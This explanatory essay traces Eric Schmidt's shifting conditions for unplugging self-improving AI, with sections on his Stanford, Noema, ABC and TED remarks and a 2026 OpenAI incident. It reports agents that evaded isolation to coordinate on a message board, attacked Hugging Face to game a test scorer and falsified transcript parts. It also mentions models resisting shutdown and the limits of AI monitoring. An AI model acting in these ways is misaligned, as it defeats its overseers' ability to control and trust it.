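# Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement and unplugging AI, 2024–2025

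## Who Schmidt is, what self-improving AI means, and his first calls to unplug it

Eric Schmidt is an American computer scientist and businessman who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. He has since become a prominent commentator on artificial intelligence, and he has told several audiences that people may one day have to "unplug" it. He means shutting down an AI system that has crossed a danger point, sometimes literally, by cutting its electricity, and sometimes figuratively. The event that he says should trigger the shutdown differs between his statements.

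Schmidt worked at Bell Labs, Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory and Sun Microsystems, and ran the software company Novell, before Google's founders hired him. According to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023), he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, from 2015 to 2018 and its technical adviser until 2020, and he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, from 2016 to 2020. He also led the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal advisory body, from 2018 to 2021. He then co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in AI and other technologies. Goldman's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (2025) identified him as its chair and major funder. He wrote two books on AI with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state: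 *The Age of AI* (2021, with Daniel Huttenlocher) and *Genesis* (2024, with Craig Mundie).

He also invests in AI. In a 2024 talk at Stanford, transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, he said he had "invested lots of money in the little companies" that compete with the AI giants. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful* criticised him for warning about the technology while promoting his own AI defence start-up. At SCSP's 2025 exhibition, Goldman reported, he said he wanted some government money to go to companies that build defensive drone swarms. These interests probably don't explain his remarks about unplugging AI, since calling for AI to be switched off is an unlikely way to promote AI investments. They are more relevant to his argument that the United States must out-build China, which supports spending on the kind of technology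 he funds.

Schmidt was slow to believe that AI would matter much. "I was proven completely wrong," he told a security conference in February 2017 (Hackett, 2017, *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*). He had thought that machine learning would not "scale" or generalise beyond narrow tasks. (Scaling now usually means making models more capable by adding data, chips and electricity.) He changed his mind after a Google experiment in 2012, when a system running on thousands of processors learned to recognise cats in thumbnail images from YouTube. In 2017 he still thought general AI was decades away and described apocalyptic scenarios as philosophical questions that nobody was facing yet, but within about seven years he was talking about unplugging AI.

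### Recursive self-improvement

Schmidt warns most often about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the improved system does the same.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. To make a better one today, researchers propose a change to the training method or the data, write the code for it, and train small models to see whether it helps. The changes that work go into a long and expensive training run. A model that can program can take over parts of this process, such as writing the code, launching the small experiments and reading the results. If the new model is a better researcher than its predecessor, it does the next round faster or finds changes that its predecessor would have missed. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* gives the premise as "AI is code,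 and now AI can code." GV is an investment firm that has put money into a company founded to build such a system.

Self-improvement won't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. The gains compound if each generation makes research much faster, but the rounds of improvement can continue for years at an ordinary pace if good ideas get harder to find or experiments still have to wait for chips and electricity.

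Schmidt uses "recursive self-improvement" for at least three things. One is a model that learns without anyone telling it what to learn. At Harvard in December 2025, he defined the term as "when it's learning on its own" and added, "This is not true today," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025).

Schmidt has also applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to AI that speeds up human researchers. In an SCSP talk in April 2025, transcribed on the web page *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he said that computers were generating around 10 to 20% of the code in the research programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and similar groups, and added, "That's called recursive self improvement." By the usual definition, it is at most a beginning. If writing code fills half of a researcher's week, and AI takes over a fifth of that code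 without using any of the researcher's time, the researcher saves a tenth of the week, and a ten-week project takes nine. That is a useful gain, but people still choose the experiments and judge the results, so the pace of the project still depends on them.

City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* reported that Schmidt, at an SCSP event that same spring, described a loop in which AI generates hypotheses, tests them in robotic laboratories and uses the results to improve further, without people. "The computers are now doing self-improvement," he said.

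In April 2025 Schmidt said self-improvement was under way, and eight months later he said it was "not true today". The two statements are consistent if he meant AI-assisted research in the first and independent learning in the second, but he did not say so. The difference affects when his warnings call for unplugging AI. If 10 to 20% machine-written code counts as recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement is the point at which to unplug AI, then AI had already reached that point when he gave the April talk. Nobody, including Schmidt, treated it that way. His warnings make sense only if the condition for unplugging is independent learning or the closed loop.

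Schmidt half-jokingly calls the belief that self-improving AI and superintelligence are a few years away the "San Francisco consensus", because it is common among AI developers in that city. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI smarter than all humans combined, while others use it for AI that far exceeds any single human. Superintelligence comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches able humans across most intellectual work, though people differ on how capable it must be to qualify.

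### The Harvard talk

Schmidt has not favoured slowing AI development in advance. In April 2023, he opposed calls for a six-month pause, arguing that it would benefit China, Fortune (2023) reported. Unplugging is consistent with that position because developers carry on until a system crosses the line, and somebody switches it off only then.

He put the idea to a Harvard audience in a talk called "Our AI Future: Hopes and Hurdles Ahead". A user named Nikola posted a transcript of the passage, which comes about 71 minutes into the recording, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The date of the talk is uncertain, but Nikola's post was online by 1 May 2024. The talk may have been the forum with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison on 11 October 2023, which The Harvard Crimson (2023) covered. This is only a guess, because the Harvard Gazette's report of that evening includes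 neither the title nor any remark about unplugging.

"As long as the system isn't busy learning on its own, you're okay," Schmidt told the audience. He then said he would "parrot Sam's speech at OpenAI", presumably meaning Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. In this account, AGI arrives within a few years. Some years later, the computers start talking to each other, "probably in a language that we can't understand", and their collective superintelligence rises very rapidly. The forecast seems to be Altman's as retold by Schmidt, who gave his own response, "We're going to unplug them all."

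Nikola introduced the passage as Schmidt's view of what should happen if recursive self-improvement starts. Schmidt opened with self-improvement, but he proposed unplugging a population of computers that were communicating with each other.

Schmidt illustrates the danger with a story in which an "evil person" tells a computer to learn everything, try really hard and start at once. The computer learns French, science and politics. In time it learns about electricity, finds out that it needs it, and decides that it needs more. It hacks into a hospital and takes the hospital's electricity.

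AI-safety researchers would recognise this pattern as instrumental convergence, in which very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones because more power and more computing help with nearly anything. The computer in the story gathers knowledge and then resources, but not out of hostility to the hospital. It doesn't improve itself recursively, since it never rewrites its own code or builds a successor. A person gave it the order, though nobody asked for the method it used. The story works well enough as an argument that open-ended instructions are dangerous, but the claim that danger begins when AI starts to build better AI needs a separate argument.

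Schmidt added that most people in the industry who had thought about it expected "a very serious regulatory response" once self-improvement began, and that this made sense to him. In the passage Nikola transcribed, he did not name a law that would permit a shutdown or a body that would order one.

### The Noema interview

Schmidt gave a fuller version in May 2024, in an interview with Nathan Gardels titled *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. Gardels, who edits the Berggruen Institute's magazine *Noema*, opened by asking, among other things, when and how to stop AI. Schmidt began with three trends: longer context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once), AI agents, and "text to action", his phrase for turning a plain-language request into working software.

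Most people in the field use "agent" for an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without a human instruction at each step. Schmidt defined it in *Noema* as a large language model that can learn something new. His example was an agent that reads all of chemistry, forms hypotheses, tests them in a laboratory and adds the results to what it knows. He expected there to be millions of agents. At some point, he said, different people's agents would work together to solve new problems, and some people believed the agents would develop their own language. At that point, he said, "we won't understand what the models are doing." He raised the idea of literally unplugging the computer, and said that the problem, and in his view the limit, would come when agents communicate and act "in ways that we as humans do not understand".

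This is a more usable stopping condition than self-improvement, which comes in degrees. An inspector can check whether a person can read the messages that agents send each other. But Schmidt also applied the condition to agents that *do things* in ways people do not understand. That is far looser, because researchers could not fully explain the inner workings of the language models already on sale in 2024. A moment later, he undercut the idea of a clear line. "There won't be one day when we realize 'Oh, my God,'" he said, since capabilities would build up month by month. Such a gradual buildup would make it harder to decide when to unplug a system.

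Gardels asked how and when one pulls the plug, and whether regulation shouldn't come earlier. Schmidt replied that people from the technology industry were working with Western governments, which had set up institutes to monitor the most advanced models, and that well-run Western companies with shareholders and exposure to lawsuits would be fine. He did not say how to pull the plug. He said monitoring would eventually mean "AI checking AI", because the job was too hard for humans alone. He worried instead about proliferation, above all through models that anyone can download and run. Unplugging is hard to apply to such models, since nobody can recall copies that are already running in other countries.

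Recursive self-improvement came up separately, when the conversation turned to China. Schmidt said that his discussions there mostly concerned biological and cyber threats. He described the long-term threat as a model that runs on its own through chain-of-thought (step-by-step) reasoning and "just learns and gets smarter and smarter". When that happened, or when agents began to interact with each other, he said, the threats would be very different. He and his colleagues were not ready to discuss those threats with anyone "because we don't understand them".

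Schmidt's proposals to China were modest. Under a "no-surprise rule", a country about to train something completely new at the frontier of AI would have to tell the other side. He compared this with ballistic missile launches, which the major powers track and acknowledge so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. He also wanted safety agreements for powerful training runs, and cited biology's four biosafety levels as the precedent. He acknowledged that treaties would be very difficult, that his own talks were informal (diplomats call this "Track II"), and that neither side had an actionable proposal in front of it.

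The rule has one clear advantage over unplugging, which is that notice comes before the training run and a shutdown comes after. But training runs are harder to detect than missile launches. Radar and satellites can pick up a launch even if the country responsible doesn't announce it, while a training run inside a data centre can look from outside much like any other heavy use of computers. The rule would therefore need inspectors or a good deal of trust. It also doesn't require anyone's permission for a training run or prevent the run from going ahead.

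Schmidt suspected that both countries would end up with a few extremely powerful computers capable of "autonomous invention", and that they would keep them running on army bases, behind barbed wire and machine guns. Computers that invent on their own are close to what he elsewhere wants to unplug.

He gave looser advice to the Sydney Dialogue, an Australian policy conference, saying "when they're doing their own thing, we unplug them." ChannelNews' *Ex-Google Boss Says We Will Need To ‘Unplug’ AI*, which reported the remark, is undated, so it doesn't help establish when he first used the line. The Harvard and *Noema* remarks do, because both came more than six months before the ABC television interview of 15 December 2024 that made the idea famous.

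### Old quotations in September 2026

On September 14, 2026, the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that warnings from inside the AI industry had revived the argument over whether advanced AI could escape human control. The same day, Gardels (2026) quoted Schmidt's *Noema* answer again in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, noting that it was over two years old and linking to a video clip of it.

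A week later, the Bosnian news site Dnevnik.ba was less careful. Its article *Bivši šef Google* (2026), whose title is advice to switch off artificial intelligence, presented that advice as Schmidt's direct answer to a question about the future. It credited the *Times of India* and set the advice beside that month's resignations and warnings, without mentioning 2024. Yet the content matches the 2024 interview almost point for point: the three trends, the thousand-step recipes within five years, the agent that studies chemistry, Python, the private language and pulling the plug. Noema's *Eric Schmidt*, the magazine's page for his work, dates that interview to 21 May 2024. Schmidt therefore cannot have been responding to the events of 2026, such as OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment, which Gardels described in his essay.

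In the interview *Noema* printed in 2024, edited for clarity and brevity, Schmidt's key lines are questions: "Pull the plug? Literally unplug the computer?" In Gardels's 2026 quotation, placed beneath the clip, they are a recommendation: "So you know what we should do? Pull the plug." The Bosnian article has the recommendation too, in translation, and mentions platforms where people will find agents to use. That detail is missing from the printed interview, which suggests that the article's quotations come from the recording. If the later wording follows the clip, Schmidt was firmer in May 2024 than *Noema*'s readers could tell at the time.

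## The 2024 Stanford talk and the removal of its video

Schmidt also gave the three-part forecast from his *Noema* interview to a class at Stanford University. Stanford put the recording on YouTube in August 2024 and took it down at his request about a day later, after his remark about Google's working hours had spread on social media. The press covered that remark and his advice about copying TikTok but mostly said little about the forecast.

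His host was the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose course syllabus, *The AI Awakening* (2024), lists Schmidt's class for 9 April 2024. Quartz dated the talk to July, but the syllabus is better evidence because Brynjolfsson last updated it on 15 May and still listed Schmidt under 9 April. In the recording, the two men also mention that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, is due in two weeks, which fits the date of Hoffman's class, 23 April. So Schmidt spoke to the students six weeks before *Noema* published its interview, and his "next year" ran to April 2025.

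Stanford's School of Engineering posted the video on Tuesday 13 August, according to Shibu. *Fortune* reported the Google remark the next morning, in Royle's *Google’s ex-CEO blames working from home for the company’s AI struggles* (2024). The full recording had more than 40,000 views by that afternoon, and a clip reached 1.4 million on social media, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google CEO blames “work life balance” for Google’s AI missteps* (2024). The same day, Schmidt emailed the *Wall Street Journal*: "I misspoke about Google and their work hours. I regret my error." The *Journal* reported that he had asked for the video to be removed. He gave no further explanation. Copies and transcripts soon circulated.

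### The remark about Google

Brynjolfsson asked why Google, whose researchers invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), had lost the initiative to OpenAI and Anthropic. He had already asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without getting "a very sharp answer". Schmidt replied that Google had put work-life balance, going home early and working from home ahead of "winning", while startups succeed "because the people work like hell". He argued that losing time does far more harm in AI than in the contest between Coke and Pepsi, because AI has network effects, meaning that a product gains value as more people use it.

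That may be a fair argument for hurrying, but it doesn't explain why Google fell behind. Google and OpenAI asked staff to come in three days a week, according to Royle's follow-up, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt apologizes for remote-work rant against old employer* (2024), and Anthropic let people work from home for 75% of the week. Brynjolfsson had just said that Anthropic's model topped the last leaderboard he saw, so the company leading that ranking had the loosest rules of the three. The Alphabet Workers Union instead blamed understaffing, layoffs and shifting priorities. Schmidt also left Google in 2020, before working from home became normal there, so he wasn't speaking from first-hand experience.

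He withdrew only the claim about Google's hours. In September 2025 he told the *All-In* podcast that he did not believe in remote work, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns U.S. tech workers*. He said American companies were competing against China's "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. China outlawed the schedule in 2021, but Schmidt insisted that all of its technology companies still followed it.

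### The advice about TikTok

American lawmakers were trying to ban TikTok at the time. Schmidt told the students that if TikTok was banned, each of them should tell a language model: "Make me a copy of TikTok, steal all the users, steal all the music." They should also tell it to add their own preferences, produce the program within 30 seconds and release it. If the app did not go viral within an hour, the model should try something different along the same lines.

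He came back to the example when a student asked about getting AI to do what people want. "I was not arguing that you should illegally steal everybody's music," he said. But he added that a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose product became popular would hire lawyers to "go clean the mess up", and that if nobody used the product, the theft wouldn't matter. He then asked the class not to quote him, and Brynjolfsson pointed out that he was on camera.

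Schmidt took back very little with this qualification. He denied recommending theft, then described copying first and settling later as the way Silicon Valley works, having just said he hoped the students would all become entrepreneurs there. Later in the class, he predicted that the lawsuits over AI training data would end similarly, with companies paying a set share of revenue, much as broadcasters pay for songs. A spokesperson declined to comment on the TikTok advice, according to *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok’s IP* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Schmidt apologized only for his remarks about Google's working hours, and he does not seem to have withdrawn the TikTok advice.

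### What he predicted

Schmidt used the TikTok command to illustrate a forecast. He said that very large context windows, AI agents and text to action would arrive "in the next year". Once companies delivered them at scale, he said, they would have a much bigger effect than social media. Schmidt answered "Very soon" when Brynjolfsson asked whether this would all happen within the next year or two.

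He described the context window as a model's short-term memory. He estimated that a model took about 18 months to prepare, train and fine-tune, so it was always out of date when it was released. A user with a large context window could paste in text about recent events, or 20 books, and ask about them. He conceded that models tended to forget the middle of a long text.

To illustrate agents, Schmidt used the chemistry example that he repeated in *Noema*, but at Stanford he named a real system, ChemCrow, whose hypotheses a laboratory tests overnight. He summed up text to action as "language to Python", referring to the dominant programming language in AI work. He said everyone on the planet would have a programmer who did as they asked.

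The TikTok command needs all three capabilities. Text to action turns the request into an app. The context window holds the user's preferences, the code and a record of earlier attempts. The agent releases the app, waits an hour, checks how many people are using it and decides what to change. At a little over an hour per attempt, one person could test more than 20 versions a day, whereas a team that needs three months per version would test four a year. Most of the gain comes from the number of attempts, so the first version doesn't have to be good.

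The code is the easy part to copy, though. People use TikTok because other people do, the same kind of network effect Schmidt brought up when he talked about Google, and an agent cannot copy those users along with the software. The owners of the music can also sue. An hour is a short time to judge an app, since a good one can easily go unnoticed for longer.

The command also resembles the one in a story Schmidt told at Harvard, in which a computer ordered to learn everything takes a hospital's electricity. Both instructions set a goal without limiting the means, which Schmidt presented as a danger at Harvard and a business opportunity at Stanford.

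### How the forecast turned out

The "very large" context windows that Schmidt predicted at Stanford arrived on time, though they are not infinite. He put Anthropic's limit at 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and said that it was heading for a million, with others aiming for ten million. A year later, in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with a window of one million tokens, and Meta released Llama 4 Scout with an advertised ten million.

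Small examples of text to action already existed when Schmidt made the forecast. He told the class about a hackathon where the winning team typed an instruction to fly a drone between two towers, and the model wrote the Python code and flew the drone in a simulator. He thought good programmers would have needed a week or two to do the same. It was still uncertain whether text to action would work on large programs that people depend on.

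Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He supervised the work himself. He wanted to get rid of recurring memory errors, many of which the Rust compiler rejects before a program can run. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the work by hand.

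Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude wrote the results as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. The first full run went wrong within two minutes because the instances were running commands that disturbed each other's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands, then divided the job among 64 instances.

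At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, they then had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix, and fixed some of them while Sumner's team slept. After several more days they got the new version to pass Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The work would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

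The port also shows how engineers work without an infinite context window. Assuming about ten tokens a line, Bun's source code is more than five million tokens long, too much for a million-token window. Sumner's agents worked on small pieces and shared written notes, including a file on how each part of the program should handle memory. He deliberately gave the reviewers separate windows, a benefit that a single enormous window would have lost. A reviewer saw only the proposed change and none of the writer's reasoning, so it was less likely to accept the writer's mistakes.

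These were agents in the ordinary sense, but they fit Schmidt's definition less well because it requires an agent to learn. In the Bun port, most of the learning went into the shared notes and instructions, and Sumner read the output and decided when to change the process.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. But Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and is a harsh critic of Bun, accepts that the port succeeded. "I didn't think the technology was there," Kelley (2026) wrote in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. "But he did it." Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his computer, which is evidence that Anthropic was already shipping the new Bun to customers.

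Kelley's objection is about quality. He argued that the same tests had missed plenty of bugs in the Zig version, so passing them doesn't show that a million lines no person has reviewed are reliable. That is a good point, and the Rust compiler only partly solves the problem. It catches many memory errors that the tests missed, but it can't check whether a program does what its users want. Sumner also kept the new code close to the original and left some of it in Rust's "unsafe" mode, where the compiler checks less.

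Sumner's agents began on 4 May 2026, so text to action came true for large programs about a month after the two years Brynjolfsson had suggested were up. The Bun port still took far longer than Schmidt's 30 seconds. The agents also had the original's complete source code and a million checks for detecting their mistakes, which a student copying TikTok would lack. Gergely thought that anyone repeating the port would need an excellent set of tests and an engineer who knew the program very well. The port is poor evidence for the future Schmidt had imagined, in which everybody has a programmer, including people who can't program.

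His comparison with social media is harder to judge, because he did not say what he would measure or when.

### What he told the class about danger

Schmidt did not mention unplugging at Stanford, so the video's removal does not suggest that he was withdrawing a warning about AI. He did describe a problem that bears on when to unplug. A model may have learned something harmful, such as a new way to combine chemicals, and its testers may not know what to ask to find out. An informal group he led had advised the Biden administration to make developers report the use of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure he called arbitrary. He expected such thresholds to lose their meaning as developers learned to train parts of a model separately and join them, and said, "We may not be able to keep people safe from these new things."

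A few minutes later he was much calmer. He compared AI models to teenagers, whose thinking adults do not fully understand but whom society manages to live with. He said people would probably have systems that they could not fully characterise, but would understand the limits of what those systems could do. "We'll get pretty good at it," he said. He expected an industry of AI systems built to attack other AI systems and find their weaknesses.

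Six weeks later, in *Noema*, Schmidt said the time to pull the plug was when agents act in ways people do not understand. The two positions are compatible if a person can know what a system cannot do without knowing how it works, as a bank can cap withdrawals without knowing what the money is for. Such limits are easier to know for a fixed program than for an agent that invents new methods, and Schmidt did not tell the students how anyone would establish them.

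Schmidt's mistake about Google is weak evidence against his warnings, because it concerned the office rules of a company he had left, and he withdrew the remark the day after Stanford posted the video. His software forecast succeeded, but this is only weak evidence for the warnings, because he had invested in several companies that were building tools for programmers and could see early versions working. He had no comparable evidence when he talked about unplugging a self-improving AI, since nobody had yet tried to shut one down.

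He also told the class that he often changed his mind, saying, "Every six months I oscillate." He had thought Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was the stupidest idea he had ever heard, but said it now seemed to have worked. Six months earlier he had believed that smaller companies were catching up with the leading AI developers, and had invested accordingly, but by April he thought the gap was growing.

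## The December 2024 ABC interview and whether unplugging could work

On 15 December 2024, eight months after the Stanford class, Schmidt discussed *Genesis* on ABC's *This Week* and made his best-known remark about unplugging AI. Host George Stephanopoulos read a line from the book about machines that would soon find their own objectives. Schmidt agreed that computers would soon be running on their own and deciding what they wanted to do, according to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 12-15-24* (2024). He said people would bring this about through a series of decisions, beginning with agents, moving on to "more powerful goals", and eventually telling the computer to "learn everything and do everything". He called that a dangerous point and added, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it."

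This was milder than his line at Harvard, "We're going to unplug them all." On ABC he only wanted people to think about it.

Stephanopoulos asked whether such a system could counter an attempt to unplug it. Schmidt replied that in theory there had better be somebody with a "hand on the plug metaphorically", and in the same sentence he moved on to the "polymath in your pocket" that AI would give everyone. That doesn't answer the objection, because Stephanopoulos had asked about a system clever enough to keep the plug from working. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, but the evaluation group METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside four leading AI companies could not have kept a rogue operation going against a determined effort to shut it down, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

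Near the end, Stephanopoulos asked which three orders Schmidt would give to control AI if he were emperor of the world for an hour. Schmidt gave two, and neither was to unplug it. The first was to make sure that the West wins, with more money, hardware and people. The second was to identify the worst possible cases and build a second AI system to watch the first. "Humans will not be able to police AI," he said, but AI systems should be able to. The interview ended before he gave a third order, perhaps because he ran out of time.

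The press made Schmidt sound more worried about the shutdown itself than he was. Windows Central's *Former Google lead says we should "seriously think" about pulling the plug* ran the unplugging line straight into "It's going to be hugely hard", as if he meant that switching the system off would be difficult. He had said those words earlier, in his first answer, about using AI while preserving human dignity and values. Windows Central credited *Fortune*, where Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, had quoted the line correctly. But Confino also wrote, in summarizing Schmidt's views, that humans must ensure the AI can't counteract a shutdown, a problem that Stephanopoulos, not Schmidt, had raised.

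Schmidt had been more definite about off switches two days earlier. Asked in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024) whether AI systems should have kill switches, he said, "We're going to have them." His example was a red button that disconnects a house from the internet when an adversary attacks it online, which would protect the house but leave the attacker's AI running.

### When to unplug

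Schmidt gave his longest list of stopping conditions in an interview with the technologist Bilawal Sidhu at the TED conference, recorded on 11 April 2025 according to TED's description of *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025). In Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he asks the audience to imagine that they are all agents working together and that one of them decides a computer language would be more efficient than a human one. "The correct answer is unplug you, right?" he says, because people would no longer know what the agents were doing. He then lists further points at which he says the industry believes in "metaphorically" unplugging a system.

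| Date | Occasion | When to unplug |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2024 | Harvard talk | Computers learn on their own and talk in a language people can't understand |
| May 2024 | *Noema* | Agents communicate and act in ways people do not understand |
| December 2024 | ABC | The system can self-improve |
| April 2025 | TED | Agents invent a private language; AI improves itself in a way people can't control; AI gets direct access to weapons; AI copies itself elsewhere without permission |
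| December 2025 | Harvard forum | "It is not agreed to where that point is" |

The ABC condition would be met first, since a system may be able to improve itself before it does so. At TED, Schmidt's condition was self-improvement that people can't control, which he described as a computer that is "off learning" when nobody knows what it is learning. Under that condition, a company could let its AI build better AI as long as the company believed it was in control. The two conditions could be met years apart, and a company that wanted to keep going would naturally prefer the TED condition.

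Access to weapons is a different sort of condition because people normally have to grant it. It works better as a rule for armies than as a warning sign, and Schmidt treated it as a rule later in the interview, when he endorsed the Pentagon's requirement for meaningful human control.

By December 2025 Schmidt was less sure that anyone had settled the matter. The Harvard Crimson reported that he told the Harvard forum somebody would have to raise their hand and say "We just went too far", but that there was no agreement on when. This need not contradict the TED list. People can agree that uncontrolled self-improvement is dangerous and still disagree about how much of it is too much, but they would need to know that limit to decide when to unplug a system.

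### Detecting the threshold

Stephanopoulos asked whether there was any way to know if a company had skipped its safety tests. "Well, we'll discover it after it occurs," Schmidt said. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests that people also discover only afterward that agents have started to work together.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

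People could mostly read the messages, which were far from a private language. The agents wrote in a terse English shorthand, with capitalised words joined by underscores. In one request, an agent describes its task as "TASK_IMPOSSIBLE" and asks another, "CAN_YOU_SHARE_DETAILS". They also had some jargon, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen an answer it believed would disqualify it. Even METR's investigators, experts who were studying the messages full time, misread one important word. They took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

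Schmidt's private-language condition would therefore not have called for unplugging these agents. Nor would most of his other conditions, since the agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score rather than weapons, successors or copies of themselves. A better trigger would have been any communication, in any language, between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, though that would work only if somebody was monitoring them. According to Redwood Research, a safety research group that took part in the investigation, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

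The volume of messages supports Schmidt's view that humans can't police AI alone. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The second AI in Schmidt's order as emperor would therefore have a lot to check, but at present it would miss things, and the AI it watched might tamper with the evidence.

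### Who acts, and what keeps running

Schmidt has not named anyone who would order a shutdown. On ABC he said that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions", a view he credited to Kissinger. He added that governments weren't yet doing what was needed but would "because they'll have to". In 2026 the companies were still deciding for themselves. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause is fairly close to what Schmidt had in mind and shows that a leading company can stop when it is frightened enough, though OpenAI stopped only after its agents had attacked another company.

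A company is also poorly placed to decide whether to unplug its own best model. Schmidt told Stephanopoulos that competition was so fierce that a company might skip safety tests and release something harmful. A company willing to skip a test to save time would probably not switch off a model that had just put it ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) when Anthropic temporarily changed its pace of development that summer, saying the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

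A company can unplug a model only on its own computers. Self-copying is probably the clearest of the conditions Schmidt listed at TED, because a model either has copied itself to outside computers or hasn't. It is also the oddest, because unplugging the original no longer solves the problem once a copy is elsewhere. The company would have to act when the model tried to copy itself or prepared to. Shutting down the original after a copy escaped would still be of some use, since it would prevent further copies and a large escaped model would have to find a lot of expensive hardware to run on. Models that developers publish for anyone to download are even harder to shut down. At TED, Schmidt asked what happens when a really dangerous one reaches "the Osama bin Ladens of the world", and answered, "We don't know."

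### Winning the race

The rival problem is the most serious one for Schmidt because it comes from his own arguments. Later in the ABC interview he described AI scientists that do their own research. He said that replacing a thousand human scientists with a million of these would speed up progress so much that competitors would struggle to catch up, and that it was crucial for America to win that race. On PBS he had explained that by AI scientists he meant "computers developing AI", which is recursive self-improvement. He therefore expects the race to be decided by the same development that should make people think about unplugging.

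Schmidt has mostly favoured racing. On PBS he said there was "no scenario" in which countries could develop AI together, as physicists share the CERN laboratory in Switzerland. At TED he rejected a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, that companies stop developing AI agents, saying that stopping things "in a globally competitive market doesn't really work". In March 2026 he told Peter Diamandis's Abundance Summit that AI was "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). He said, "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down," and wanted America to do whatever it took to win.

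Schmidt could reply that stopping a machine is different from stopping a technology. An airline can ground a plane even though no government could abolish aviation. He could add that an AI its owner can't control isn't worth having, so the owner has a selfish reason to unplug it, whatever China does. Few organisations could face that decision, since he thinks only the United States and China are willing to spend what the most advanced systems cost.

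This reply is good when the danger is obvious, but weaker when the owner can't yet tell whether it is losing control or winning, because rapid self-improvement could look much the same in both cases. Schmidt also told the TED audience that a country six months behind in the race to superintelligence might never catch up. An owner who believed that would see a six-month shutdown as giving its rival a permanent lead, and would need very strong evidence before unplugging the system.

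### Superintelligence Strategy

In March 2025, a month before TED, Schmidt published an answer to the rival problem, "Superintelligence Strategy", with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper's central idea is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

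A country close to building superintelligence puts its rivals in danger, because it could lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, whether by secretly degrading its training runs or by physically attacking its data centres. A country that expects this has much less to gain from a bid for dominance and may hold back. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of action before the rival has finished.

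At TED, Schmidt acted out the argument by playing "Mr. Evil", who was six months behind Sidhu in developing AI. He said he would try to steal Sidhu's code, then send in spies, then tamper with the model, and bomb the data centre if all of that failed. "Now do you think I'm insane?" he asked, and said that nuclear rivals were already having such conversations.

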